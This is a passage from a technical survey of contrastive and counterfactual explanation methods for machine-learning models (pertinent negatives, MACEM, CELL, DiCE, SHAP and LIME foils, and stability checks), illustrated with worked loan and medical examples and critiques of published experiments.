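| Contrastive explanations method | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | no equivalent |
| LIME | 86.6% | no equivalent |

LIME and LRP don't produce pertinent positives, so the researchers used the features with positive relevance instead. With 45 invoices, the gap between 90.3% and 86.6% is less than two invoices, too small to rank the methods. The experts' approval also measures whether an explanation sounds right to someone who knows the business. If the network had relied on something absurd, such as an ID number, the experts would have rejected an accurate explanation.

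The high rating for pertinent negatives is more interesting because the other methods offered nothing comparable. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor in a high-risk country and was for a risky type of goods. The method gave the vendor's registration and the type of goods as pertinent positives. Its pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from government lists of suspect businesses, and an expert agreed that a listing would have blocked the invoice. The software used "high risk" as the alternative because reaching it took the smallest change, so an employee who wanted to know why the invoice wasn't low risk would need another way to find out.

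For the third experiment, the researchers trained a single-layer network on brain scans from 147 autistic and 146 non-autistic people, using connection strengths between 200 brain regions. They explained the predictions for ten people, five in each predicted class. For four of the five people classified as autistic, the pertinent positives lay mostly in the visual network. For all five, the pertinent negatives lay mostly in the default mode network, a group of regions that is most active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the other five people. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that these results agree with earlier findings on autism.

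However, the network was right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing "autistic". An explanation of such a weak model is poor evidence about autism, and ten people are too few to establish a pattern. The suggestion that the method could reduce errors in diagnosis remains untested.

In all three experiments, the researchers also ran the results back through the classifier. Every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. This 100% success rate follows largely from how the search works, although the researchers took it as a reason to trust the method. The software discards any candidate that fails the class condition, and Alibi returns a warning instead of an explanation if none is left. The success rate therefore shows that the search found a qualifying candidate for each of these inputs, but not that the change was the smallest possible,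 that it was realistic, or that a person would learn anything from it.

Pertinent negatives probably help most when the classes are similar, like flu and pneumonia. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that a microwave and an airplane differ in so many ways that a list of what is missing would overwhelm the reader.

### Tables and tree models

*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACEM, which needs only the model's class probabilities and can therefore explain tree ensembles. It estimates the gradient by moving the input a small distance in random directions. In the experiments, it used 50 directions at each of 100 steps, or about 5,000 model calls per search. The paper's error bound assumes that the model's output changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover the trees and forests in the experiments, whose output changes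 in jumps.

In MACEM, the no-information values are called "base values", and the user can choose them. If the user doesn't, MACEM uses the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. It scores complete rows, with dropped features set to their base values, which avoids the subtraction problem in Alibi.

For a categorical feature, MACEM maps each value to a number from 0 to 1, with rarer values getting higher numbers. If A occurs 11 times, B 6 times and C once, they map to 0, 0.5 and 1, and the software rounds to the nearest of these before it calls the model. A pertinent negative can therefore replace a category only with a rarer one. If most loan applicants own their homes, for example, the search could not change a tenant into an owner, even if owning a home would have won the tenant the loan. Two equally common categories also get the same number.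 An alternative version treats categories as unordered and averages over random draws, but it needs many more model calls.

In one example, the model rejected a loan applicant from the German Credit data. The pertinent positive showed that the model would still reject this applicant even with lower card debt and no need for a co-applicant. The pertinent negative showed that the model would approve the loan if the applicant had more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

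Dhurandhar and colleagues compared MACEM with LIME on five datasets, using a decision tree and a random forest of 100 trees. MACEM again met the class condition every time, which they say is by design. LIME doesn't produce pertinent negatives, so they approximated them by moving every feature with a positive weight to its base value. This changed the class for only 9% to 49% of inputs, depending on the dataset and model. The low figures may be due as much to the base values as to LIME. If a typical applicant already gets the same class as the applicant being explained, as with patient A and the healthy person, making the applicant more typical won't change the class.

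The experts' comparison is more informative because they didn't know which method had produced each explanation. One worked in finance and the other studied smell, and each judged 50 explanations. The table shows how many they found reasonable.

| Model and field | MACEM positives | LIME positives | MACEM negatives | LIME negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, finance | 41 | 34 | 39 | 15 |
| Tree, smell | 43 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
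| Forest, finance | 44 | 27 | 38 | 19 |
| Forest, smell | 41 | 32 | 39 | 20 |

MACEM's lead on pertinent positives is larger than in the invoice experiment and appears in all four rows, but with only one expert per field, it could partly reflect the two experts' preferences. The gap on pertinent negatives mostly shows that LIME's weights are a poor substitute for searching for them, which LIME wasn't designed to do.

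The researchers also reported in 2019 that experts in several industries were moving away from surrogate methods such as LIME because the methods didn't meet their regulatory standards. LIME is still popular in credit scoring, which suggests that this move was limited.

*Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) uses MACEM for another purpose, to train a transparent model of the whole dataset. It turns the pertinent positives and negatives of many training examples into yes-or-no features, then trains the model on those features.

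### Colour images

Brightening pixels in a colour photograph can remove something instead of adding it. For example, brightening a dark object on a white background makes it disappear. CEM-MAF, the method in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), therefore defines addition through concepts such as "bangs" or "heavy makeup". A separate function scores each concept, and a pertinent negative should raise some of these scores without lowering any. A generative network, which produces realistic pictures, keeps the changed face believable.

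The result is easy to put into words. For example, a face is classified as "not smiling" because it lacks high cheekbones, and a skin lesion is classified as a melanoma because it isn't rounder. But the explanation is only as good as the concept scores. The classifier that detects "oval face", a concept used in several of the published examples, was right only 63.7% of the time.

CEM-MAF also enforces the add-only rule less strictly than the original method. It penalises removing a concept instead of forbidding it, and in one example the search changed a woman into a man partly by removing her bangs, despite a high penalty weight of 100.

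In another example, changing the penalties changed both the reason given and the alternative class. When the search only had to stay close to the original in the generative network's internal representation, it turned a young smiling man into an old smiling woman by adding brown hair, makeup and bangs. When Luss and colleagues penalised the number of added concepts, the search added only one, and the new class was a young man who wasn't smiling.

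For pertinent positives, CEM-MAF keeps whole image patches. On the celebrity faces, it kept an average of 16 out of about 200 patches, compared with 75 for LIME. LIME's patches preserved the predicted class for only 30% of the face images, but for all of the skin lesion images. For the most common type of mole, a single patch was enough to preserve the class, which Luss and colleagues attribute to a heavy bias in the dataset. A nearly empty pertinent positive can therefore be a sign that the model defaults to one class when given very little of the image.

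Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate explanations of the face classifier. Participants found CEM-MAF slightly more useful than LIME and Grad-CAM, a method that produces heatmaps. The advantage came from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. But the pertinent negatives were text and the other explanations were highlighted pictures, so participants may have just preferred text. Participants also rated only how well they felt they understood the classifier, and the researchers didn't test their actual understanding.

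### Language models

A language model that writes free text has no predicted class to keep or change. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) replaces the class condition with a score that compares the original response with the response to an edited prompt. The score might measure how strongly the two responses contradict each other, or how much less helpful the new one is. CELL looks for the fewest edits that push the score past a threshold. In one example, changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" in a question led the model to give the opposite answer.

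CELL splits the prompt into chunks of one or more words, blanks some out and has a smaller language model fill the gaps. The simple version tries every chunk, keeps the edit with the highest score and repeats this on the rest. A prompt of 20 chunks can need 210 calls to the model, and one of 300 chunks about 45,000. The main version sets a fixed limit on calls and concentrates on the edits that look most promising. Neither version has an add-only rule or an equivalent of the pertinent positive, so they keep little of the original method beyond the search for a small change.

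Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions. With the smaller of two Llama models, single-word chunks led to a contradictory response for 58% of prompts and changed 19% of the words on average. Two-word chunks led to contradictory responses more often (71%) but also changed more of the words (26%). Three-word chunks did worse than two-word chunks on both measures, at 68% and 32%.

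The baseline was a language model asked to edit the prompt so that the new response would contradict the original one. Depending on how much randomness was allowed, 12% to 15% of the baseline's edits produced a contradiction, compared with 75% to 85% of CELL's. The baseline had one attempt, while CELL could test many edits against the contradiction score and return the best, so much of this gap again comes from the search. Another language model judged which edited prompt stayed closer in meaning to the original, and it chose CELL's 51% to 61% of the time.

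*ICX360* (2025), a toolkit for explaining language models, includes CELL and can explain a text the user chooses as well as one the model wrote. In either case, a contrast could come from the model's randomness rather than from the edit to the prompt. Running the original prompt several times and scoring the responses against each other would show how often a contrast appears without an edit.

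## Asking "why this rather than that?" with other methods

In the contrastive explanations method, the software picks the foil, which is the other class that can be reached with the smallest change to the input. The user may have a different alternative in mind. LIME, SHAP and methods that search for a counterfactual (a changed input that gets a different prediction) can all use a foil that the user chooses.

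The idea of a foil comes from philosophy. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, considers a famine in India. A farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the farmer wants to know why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton's rule is roughly that an explanation should cite a cause that has no counterpart in the foil's case. The drought therefore can't explain why India had a famine when an equally dry country didn't.

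Lipton argues that we can't answer "why this rather than that?" just by explaining the outcome and adding that it ruled out the alternative. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams both run well and Christie doesn't. The altitude helps to explain why Johnson beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams. A list of LIME weights for the predicted class has the same weakness, because it doesn't change with the rival class the reader has in mind.

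In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research on how people explain things and concluded that they ask only for contrastive explanations. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Separate full accounts of "beetle" and "spider" would leave the reader to find the difference. People often leave the alternative, or foil, unsaid. "She was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Software can't avoid this problem by assuming "rather than not", because that amounts to asking for all the causes, as Lipton argued (reported in Miller, 2017).

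Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that why-questions asked out of curiosity often have no foil. A rejected loan applicant, though, clearly has approval in mind. Based on Van Bouwel and Weber's list of possible foils, the applicant might ask why the bank rejected the loan rather than approving it, why it approved a neighbour's loan instead, or why it approved a similar loan last year. *Why this and not that?* (2025) treats the comparison between two similar cases as a logic problem whose answer is a minimal difference that separates them. In SHAP, the neighbour's application or last year's could serve as the single baseline.

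### Explaining the gap between two classes

If the foil is another class, LIME or SHAP can explain the predicted class's score minus the foil's score. Suppose a model chooses flu over pneumonia and the attributions are as follows.

| Feature | Flu score | Pneumonia score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | +2.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Fever | +1.5 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| No sputum | +0.2 | −1.1 | +1.3 |

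An explanation of the flu score alone ranks the absence of sputum last, even though that absence accounts for nearly all of the model's preference for flu. Sokol and Flach note that an image patch can similarly matter more for one class than for another.

The last column needs no new method, because the SHAP values for the difference between two outputs equal the difference between their SHAP values, provided that both runs use the same background and coalitions and keep every feature. The same holds for LIME if both fits use the same samples and features. Since LIME selects features separately for each class, it is safer to keep them all or to have LIME explain the difference directly. With only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so explaining their difference doubles every attribution.

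*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies this idea to concepts that software extracts from a neural network. It attributes the gap between two logits (the network's raw class scores) to these concepts, so a concept with a positive value favours the predicted class and one with a negative value favours the foil. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) does something similar for next-word prediction. An ordinary explanation of why the model chose "barking" usually gives most credit to the word just before it, while an explanation of why it chose "barking" instead of "crying" is more specific.

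If the user doesn't name a foil, the software needs a default. *CASE* (2025) uses the classes that the model most often confuses with the predicted one, which seems reasonable. *CLIMAX* (2023), a variant of LIME, contrasts the predicted class with all the others together, which is close to the "rather than not" question that Lipton thought unhelpful.

Explaining a class's probability already involves some comparison with other classes, because that probability can rise only if others fall. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) discusses this for gradient-based explanations. The gradient of a class's probability is a weighted contrast with every other class, with more weight on likelier classes. If a model gives flu 60%, a cold 35% and pneumonia 5%, an explanation of the flu probability gives the contrast with a cold seven times as much weight as the contrast with pneumonia.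 A doctor who wants to rule out pneumonia should therefore explain the gap between the flu and pneumonia logits.

### Using the foil as background data

SHAP compares the input with background data, so the background can represent the foil. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the person asking should choose the background deliberately. For example, someone asking why grading software gave an essay a B+ rather than an A− would compare it only with essays that got an A−.

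They tested this on a LendingClub model with five features and a threshold that accepted 15% of applications. The model predicted a 28% risk of default for one high-income borrower, so the application was rejected. Compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. Because only 15% of applications were accepted, the first comparison mainly showed how this borrower differed from other rejected applicants.

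Even with a well-chosen background, SHAP can hide a feature's large attributions because it averages over the background rows. Merrick and Taly show that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the values from comparing the input with each background row separately. For a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour, the time of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest absolute attribution in over 60% of the separate comparisons. Its attributions were positive in some comparisons and negative in others, so they mostly cancelled out. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping the background rows that give similar attributions and reporting each group separately.

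*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) goes further and uses a set of counterfactuals for the rejected applicant as the background. On three public datasets, its attributions were a better guide to useful changes than those from existing methods. According to the paper, the explanation must also give the direction of each change, because an attribution doesn't include it.

A hiring model in *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) shows how easily a reader could get the direction of an effect wrong. Among 16,029 applications with low ethics scores, the applicants' ethics answers raised the predicted chance that the firm would retain the application by an average of 8.63 percentage points, compared with the mean prediction. Raising the score by 0.25 had an estimated effect of −6.64 points, though an applicant who saw only the first figure might expect a higher score to help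 even more. The two figures come from different statistical estimates, and the second carries a warning about thin data, but they are compatible because the model favours low scores, which can put a low-scoring applicant above the average prediction.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual gives the direction and size of a change directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. For an input x and a desired output y′, their method looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

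λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the software raises its weight λ until the output is close enough. The distance d adds up the absolute changes to the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of its values from their median. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Absolute differences keep the list of changed features short, as they do in the lasso penalty. A yes-or-no feature needs a separate rule if more than half the rows share the same answer, because its MAD is then zero.

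The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search set race, coded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. After they adjusted the distance for each feature's spread, the search raised the average only to 2.9, with an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3.

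The closest counterfactual may depend on something the person can't change, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several, which they find by restarting the search from random points. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduces DiCE, which searches for a set of counterfactuals at once. DiCE minimises the average class error plus the average distance, minus a term for how much the counterfactuals differ from each other. By default, distance has a weight of 0.5 and diversity a weight of 1.

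Asking for more counterfactuals can mean that a smaller share of them work. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, ran DiCE on a hospital admissions model with 222 features. When they asked for one counterfactual per patient, 99% were valid, but with eight, only 68% were both valid and distinct. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) found that models trained on the original data performed notably worse on DiCE's counterfactuals. A lender should therefore run every suggestion through the model it uses for decisions before passing it on.

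Counterfactuals and pertinent negatives both alter the input as little as possible to change the predicted class, but the search rules differ.

| | Pertinent negative | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes | additions only | any direction |
| Foil | the easiest other class to reach | a class or score the user sets |
| Patient B (fever, class "high") | add a cough | add a cough, or lose the fever |
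| Patient A (fever and cough, class "not high") | none exists | lose the fever, or lose the cough |

The employee who wondered why a medium-risk invoice wasn't low risk could run a counterfactual search with "low risk" as the target. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations is less clear when there are only two classes, because there is only one possible foil.

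Because a counterfactual may add some things and remove others, the reader can't treat it as a list of what was missing. Like a pertinent negative, it is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual's realism matters at least as much as its closeness.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, put these methods on a common scale. They start from a set of possible inputs, called the context, and a factor, which is any condition an input might meet, such as having a fever. Then:

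- **Sufficiency** is the share of cases with the factor that also have the outcome.
- **Necessity** is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the factor.

In this example, the context is the four symptom patterns in equal shares, and the outcome is patient B's class, "high". Two patterns include a fever and one of them is classed as "high", so the fever has a sufficiency of ½. "Fever and no cough" has a sufficiency of 1, but its necessity is only ½ because a patient with a cough and no fever is also classed as "high".

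SHAP's value function measures sufficiency when the output is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. For patient B, the share of high cases is ½ if we know nothing, ½ if we know only about the fever, ½ if we know only that there is no cough, and 1 if we know both. The fever therefore adds nothing if it comes first and ½ if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, ¼. A counterfactual can also be defined by sufficiency, as the smallest change whose sufficiency for the other class is high enough. A pertinent positive is a set of features that suffices for the original class when every other feature is at its no-information value.

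Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues instead call a feature necessary if changing it, with everything else fixed, changes the outcome. By that definition, patient B's fever is fully necessary, because without it the classification would no longer be high. Anyone reporting a "necessity" score should say which definition they used.

They tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient, using 200 inputs from each dataset. To measure necessity, they let DiCE or Wachter's method change only one top-ranked feature and counted how often the search found a valid counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let all the others change, and checked how far the success rate fell.

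On German Credit, which has 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and necessity was often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features almost always produced a counterfactual. Freezing a top feature hardly reduced the success rate on German Credit or on Adult Income, a census dataset, so sufficiency was close to zero. LendingClub was a partial exception because one feature, the loan grade, dominated. When the researchers asked for one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced it. But sufficiency on LendingClub still stayed below 20% with DiCE.

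These low figures are partly due to the test. Seventeen features can change in many more ways than one can. The researchers also requested up to eight different counterfactuals per input, which a single yes-or-no feature could never supply. To count as fully sufficient, a feature would have to block every possible counterfactual, a demanding standard for one feature in a model with 20. The rankings were somewhat informative, since features with larger attributions were generally more necessary. But on the hospital data, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second.

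Changing a feature that has zero attribution can still reverse a decision. In an example from Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, a model returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features are 1. With the median input as the baseline, SHAP gives x₁ the full 1.0 and x₂ zero. Yet lowering x₂ to 0.49 changes the output to 0. SHAP misses this because it only lowers x₂ to its median of 0.5, which is just high enough to keep the output at 1. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley attributions can match how often counterfactuals change each feature, but only if the counterfactuals meet certain conditions.

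Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, searches directly for the smallest sets of features that reach a chosen level of sufficiency. On German Credit and a collection of spam emails, its best set of any given size was more sufficient than the same number of SHAP's top features. The test favoured LENS, which searches for exactly what the test measured, but the result shows that the features with the largest individual attributions need not form the best set. LENS searches every subset of features, so it quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

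### A loan with the largest attribution in the wrong place

Suppose a bank scores applications with this formula, where income and loan size are in thousands, and approves any score of 0 or more:

score = 15 + income − 3 × loan − 30 if the applicant has missed a payment

An applicant earns 40,000, wants to borrow 20,000 and has missed a payment. The score is −35, so the bank rejects the application. A typical accepted applicant earns 45,000, borrows 12,000, has never missed a payment and scores 24. With that person as the baseline, the SHAP values are −30 for the missed payment, −24 for the loan size and −5 for income. They add up to −59, the full gap between the two scores.

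| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | −5 | reject |
| Borrow 12,000, like the typical accepted applicant | −11 | reject |
| Borrow 8,000 | 1 | approve |
| Earn 75,000 | 0 | approve |
| No missed payment and borrow 18,000 | 1 | approve |

The missed payment has the largest attribution, but removing it would not reverse the decision. It isn't sufficient for rejection either, since the bank would lend this applicant 8,000 despite it. The method correctly attributes 30 of the 59 points to the missed payment, but an attribution measures only the effect of moving a feature to its baseline value. The number of missed payments can't go below zero, but the loan can be smaller than the typical 12,000, so reducing the loan can reverse the decision by itself even though it has only the second-largest attribution.

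### Contesting a decision, changing it or debugging the model

An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know which recorded facts counted against them. Attributions that compare them with accepted applicants provide a list of facts to check. If the missed payment above was a clerical error, correcting it would raise the amount the applicant could borrow from 8,000 to 18,000, which is still less than the full loan. A counterfactual can also provide evidence of discrimination. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

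Someone who wants a different result next time will get more help from several counterfactuals that hold age, race and past events fixed. The search should also allow for the effects that changing one feature has on others. Watson and colleagues explained the rejection of a 23-year-old applicant in two ways. When they treated the features as independent, one suggestion was to be 65 and own a home. When they let each change affect other features through an assumed causal model, the list included being 24, which counted as a far smaller change. It also included being female, which tells us about the model but isn't advice the applicant can use. They had set the required sufficiency to zero in this example, so none of the changes was guaranteed to work.

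A developer debugging a wrong prediction can use the correct class as a natural foil. Explaining the gap between the two class scores shows which features misled the model, and small sufficient sets can show how fragile the prediction is. Watson and colleagues studied a network that classified the review "read book forget movie" as positive. Using LENS, they found that replacing any one of "read", "forget" or "movie" with a neutral word would make the prediction negative. They used "plate" as the neutral word because the network rated its standard placeholder for unknown words as positive. For biases that affect whole groups, Wachter and colleagues think statistics over many decisions are likely to work better than explanations of single decisions.

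## Checking that an explanation is repeatable

The same applicant, model and method can produce different explanations because the software drew different random samples, the applicant's data changed slightly, or someone changed a setting. Drawing more samples reduces the random variation, but it won't help if the model really treats two similar applicants differently or if the new setting changes what the method measures. So it's worth checking each cause separately.

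### Rerunning with another seed

A random seed is a number that fixes which samples the software draws. Running the method ten or more times with the same input and settings but different seeds shows how much the results vary at random. The standard deviation of each feature's attribution across the runs measures this variation. If the sign of a feature's attribution differs between runs, the results are not a sound basis for telling the applicant that the feature raised or lowered the score.

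At LIME's default width, each of patient A's symptoms has a coefficient of +0.13 before sampling noise. With 5,000 samples, the coefficient's standard deviation between runs is about 0.055, so about 1% of runs would give the fever a negative coefficient. With 500 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.17, and almost a quarter of runs would make the fever's coefficient negative. As with Kernel SHAP, halving the noise takes four times as many samples.

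Many readers see only a short list of top features, so the overlap between lists matters too. Suppose three runs for a loan applicant give these results:

| Run | Top three features |
|---|---|
| 1 | income, loan size, missed payment |
| 2 | income, loan size, age |
| 3 | income, age, savings |

The Jaccard index is the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Runs 1 and 2 share two features out of four (0.5), runs 1 and 3 share one out of five (0.2), and runs 2 and 3 share two out of four (0.5), so the average is 0.4. Whether that is good depends on how many features the model has. If the model has only these five features, lists drawn at random would average 0.46, so the three runs agree no better than chance. With 20 features, random lists would average 0.09.

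Other measures use more of the information from repeated runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) runs LIME 50 or 100 times on each input and counts how often LIME selects each feature. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) uses one index (the VSI) for whether repeated runs select the same features and another (the CSI) for whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement.

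Fixing the seed makes every run identical because the software draws the same samples each time. A different seed would still give a different explanation, so fixing the seed hides this variation without reducing it. Someone could even try several seeds and keep the explanation they liked best. The record should include the seed, so that other people can reproduce the result, and how much the explanation varies across other seeds.

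An exact method such as TreeSHAP passes this check automatically. But if its background data are a random sample, each rerun should draw a new one. For the rejected applicant described earlier, two backgrounds of 100 rows gave top-three lists with no feature in common. The original contrastive explanations method starts its search from the same point each time, so it should normally give the same result. MACEM uses random directions, so it needs reruns. The Jaccard index can compare its feature lists across reruns, and a count of how often the search reaches the same foil is also useful.

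### Moving the input slightly

The next check uses about 20 copies of the input, with the numerical values changed by no more than a plausible recording error. Any copy whose predicted class changes is discarded, and the rest are explained with the same seed as the original. Using the same seed here keeps most of the random variation out of the comparison.

One measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, which Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, credit to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. It is the largest value, over all the copies x′, of

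‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of attributions for x and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose two features have attributions of 0.30 and 0.10, and moving the input by 0.05 standard deviations changes them to 0.24 and 0.18. The explanation has moved by √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, so the ratio is 2.

This ratio depends on the units. Recording income in euros instead of thousands of euros can make it far smaller, and explaining log-odds instead of probabilities usually makes it larger. The columns therefore need a common scale, and only explanations of the same output are comparable.

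Văduva and colleagues propose an index, CIES, that divides the change by the size of the original explanation:

CIES = 1 − (weighted average change in the attributions) / (weighted size of the original attributions)

The weights are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, starting with the most important feature. In the example above, the weights are ⅔ and ⅓, the weighted change is 0.067 and the weighted size is 0.233, so the index is 0.71. A negative index is set to zero, and an index of 1 means that the attributions didn't change.

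A large change in the attributions can come from the model rather than from a fault in the explanation. If the model's output jumps when income passes 34,000, an accurate explanation may have to change there too. Recording the change in the prediction next to the change in the attributions helps distinguish the two cases.

### Changing a setting

Testing a setting means changing only that setting, keeping the seed fixed, and comparing the change in the explanation with the differences between reruns with unchanged settings. For LIME, the obvious settings to test are the kernel width and the bins, since changing the width alone can reverse a coefficient's sign. For SHAP, they are the background data and the output scale, and for the contrastive explanations method, the no-information value and κ.

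Zhao and colleagues measured how sensitive explanations are to the kernel width by drawing 5,000 random pairs of widths. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference in width. They then took the median across all pairs, because the maximum was too hard to estimate. A median can miss a sign change in a narrow range of widths, so it is useful to also plot each coefficient against the width.

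If the explanation changes with the settings, averaging the results is rarely useful. For example, a SHAP value that compares an applicant with accepted applicants and one that compares them with all applicants can both be correct, but the average of the two describes neither comparison.

### Stable and wrong

With enough samples, LIME at its default width would give patient A's symptoms a weight of +0.13 in every run, even though removing either symptom would raise the score by 3. More samples only bring the estimate closer to the value that the settings define, and that value may be of little use to the reader.

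Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial data. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and three known features out of eight determined the class within each region. They trained a random forest and explained one input from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the data and missed the ones that mattered locally. For one input, sampling from a range a tenth as wide recovered the local features. However, they compared LIME's explanations with the rule behind the data, which the forest may not have learned exactly.

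Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. LIME selected the same features, including race and age, in repeated runs and for two different people. They considered these explanations trustworthy because they were consistent, but consistency can't establish that. Patel points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) that an explainer that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable.

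### What the repairs for LIME trade away

In OptiLIME, a method by Visani and colleagues, the user sets a required R² and the algorithm finds the largest kernel width that meets it. On a simple curve, they found that a larger width made the coefficients more stable but lowered R², so the largest acceptable width should give the most stable explanation at that level of fit. They also drop the ridge penalty, because the model's outputs contain no random error for it to smooth out.

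For patient A, requiring an R² of 0.9 gives a kernel width of about 0.37 and a coefficient of about −2.8 for each symptom, close to the real effect. With 5,000 samples, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.008, much less than at the default width. A better fit therefore doesn't always make the explanation less stable. Patient A has only four possible inputs, so every run includes close neighbours. With 20 columns, close neighbours would be rare, and a narrow kernel would make the result depend on a few samples.

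Visani and colleagues applied OptiLIME to a model that predicted the risk of death from 79 health measurements. They required an R² of 0.9 and explained the predictions for two people, which took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. The younger person's explanation needed a smaller width and was less stable. Requiring a lower R² would have made it more stable but less specific to that person, because it would have averaged over more of the model's behaviour.

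In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace LIME's instability to tiny sample weights. They explained predictions on 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten seeds for each. At a width of 0.25 and with over 2,000 samples, the top-20 lists had an average Jaccard index of only about 0.4, equivalent to two lists sharing 11 or 12 of their 20 patches. In their analysis, a picture has a weight of about 10⁻⁷ with one patch hidden and about 10⁻⁷⁰ with 10 of its 20 patches hidden. As with patient A at very small widths, the ridge penalty then outweighs the data, and the ranking is mostly noise.

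That analysis measures distance by the number of hidden patches. With cosine distance, the default for images in LIME's documentation, the half-hidden picture has a weight of about 0.50 at the same width. The explanation of the instability is convincing for the kernel that Tan and colleagues analysed, but the overlap of only 0.4 may not apply to lists produced with the documented defaults.

Tan and colleagues fix this by building the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial hides each patch with a probability that depends on the width, then counts every sample equally. Its explanation approaches LIME's as the number of samples grows, and at a width of 0.25 it gave stable lists with only 200 to 400 samples. But by the published formula, it would hide each patch in only about one in nine million samples at that width. Nearly every sample would be the original photograph, so the fit would be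 stable without revealing anything about the patches. The results at larger widths, where GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer samples than LIME, are better evidence for the method.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the original picture instead of hiding patches, so it needs no fill colour. The explanation then describes how the model responds to noise, which may differ from how it responds to a missing patch.

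BayLIME makes LIME more stable by adding prior knowledge. Its result is a weighted average of a prior estimate and the new LIME estimate, and the new estimate gets more weight as the number of samples grows. Suppose two runs give a feature +0.3 and −0.1, and the prior estimate is +0.2 with the same weight as each new estimate. The results become +0.25 and +0.05, which halves the gap between the runs. However, if the true value is −0.1, both results now have the wrong sign.

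Zhao and colleagues took their priors from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method and from a tool that looks for hidden triggers planted in a network. In 200 repeated explanations on house-price data, an informative prior improved agreement between runs, particularly with few samples. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", so BayLIME users should report where the prior came from.

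*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) chooses the samples using optimal experimental design instead of drawing them at random. Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics for placing a limited number of measurements where they are most informative. With one feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the input. The method adds slight random variation around these points and includes the input itself.

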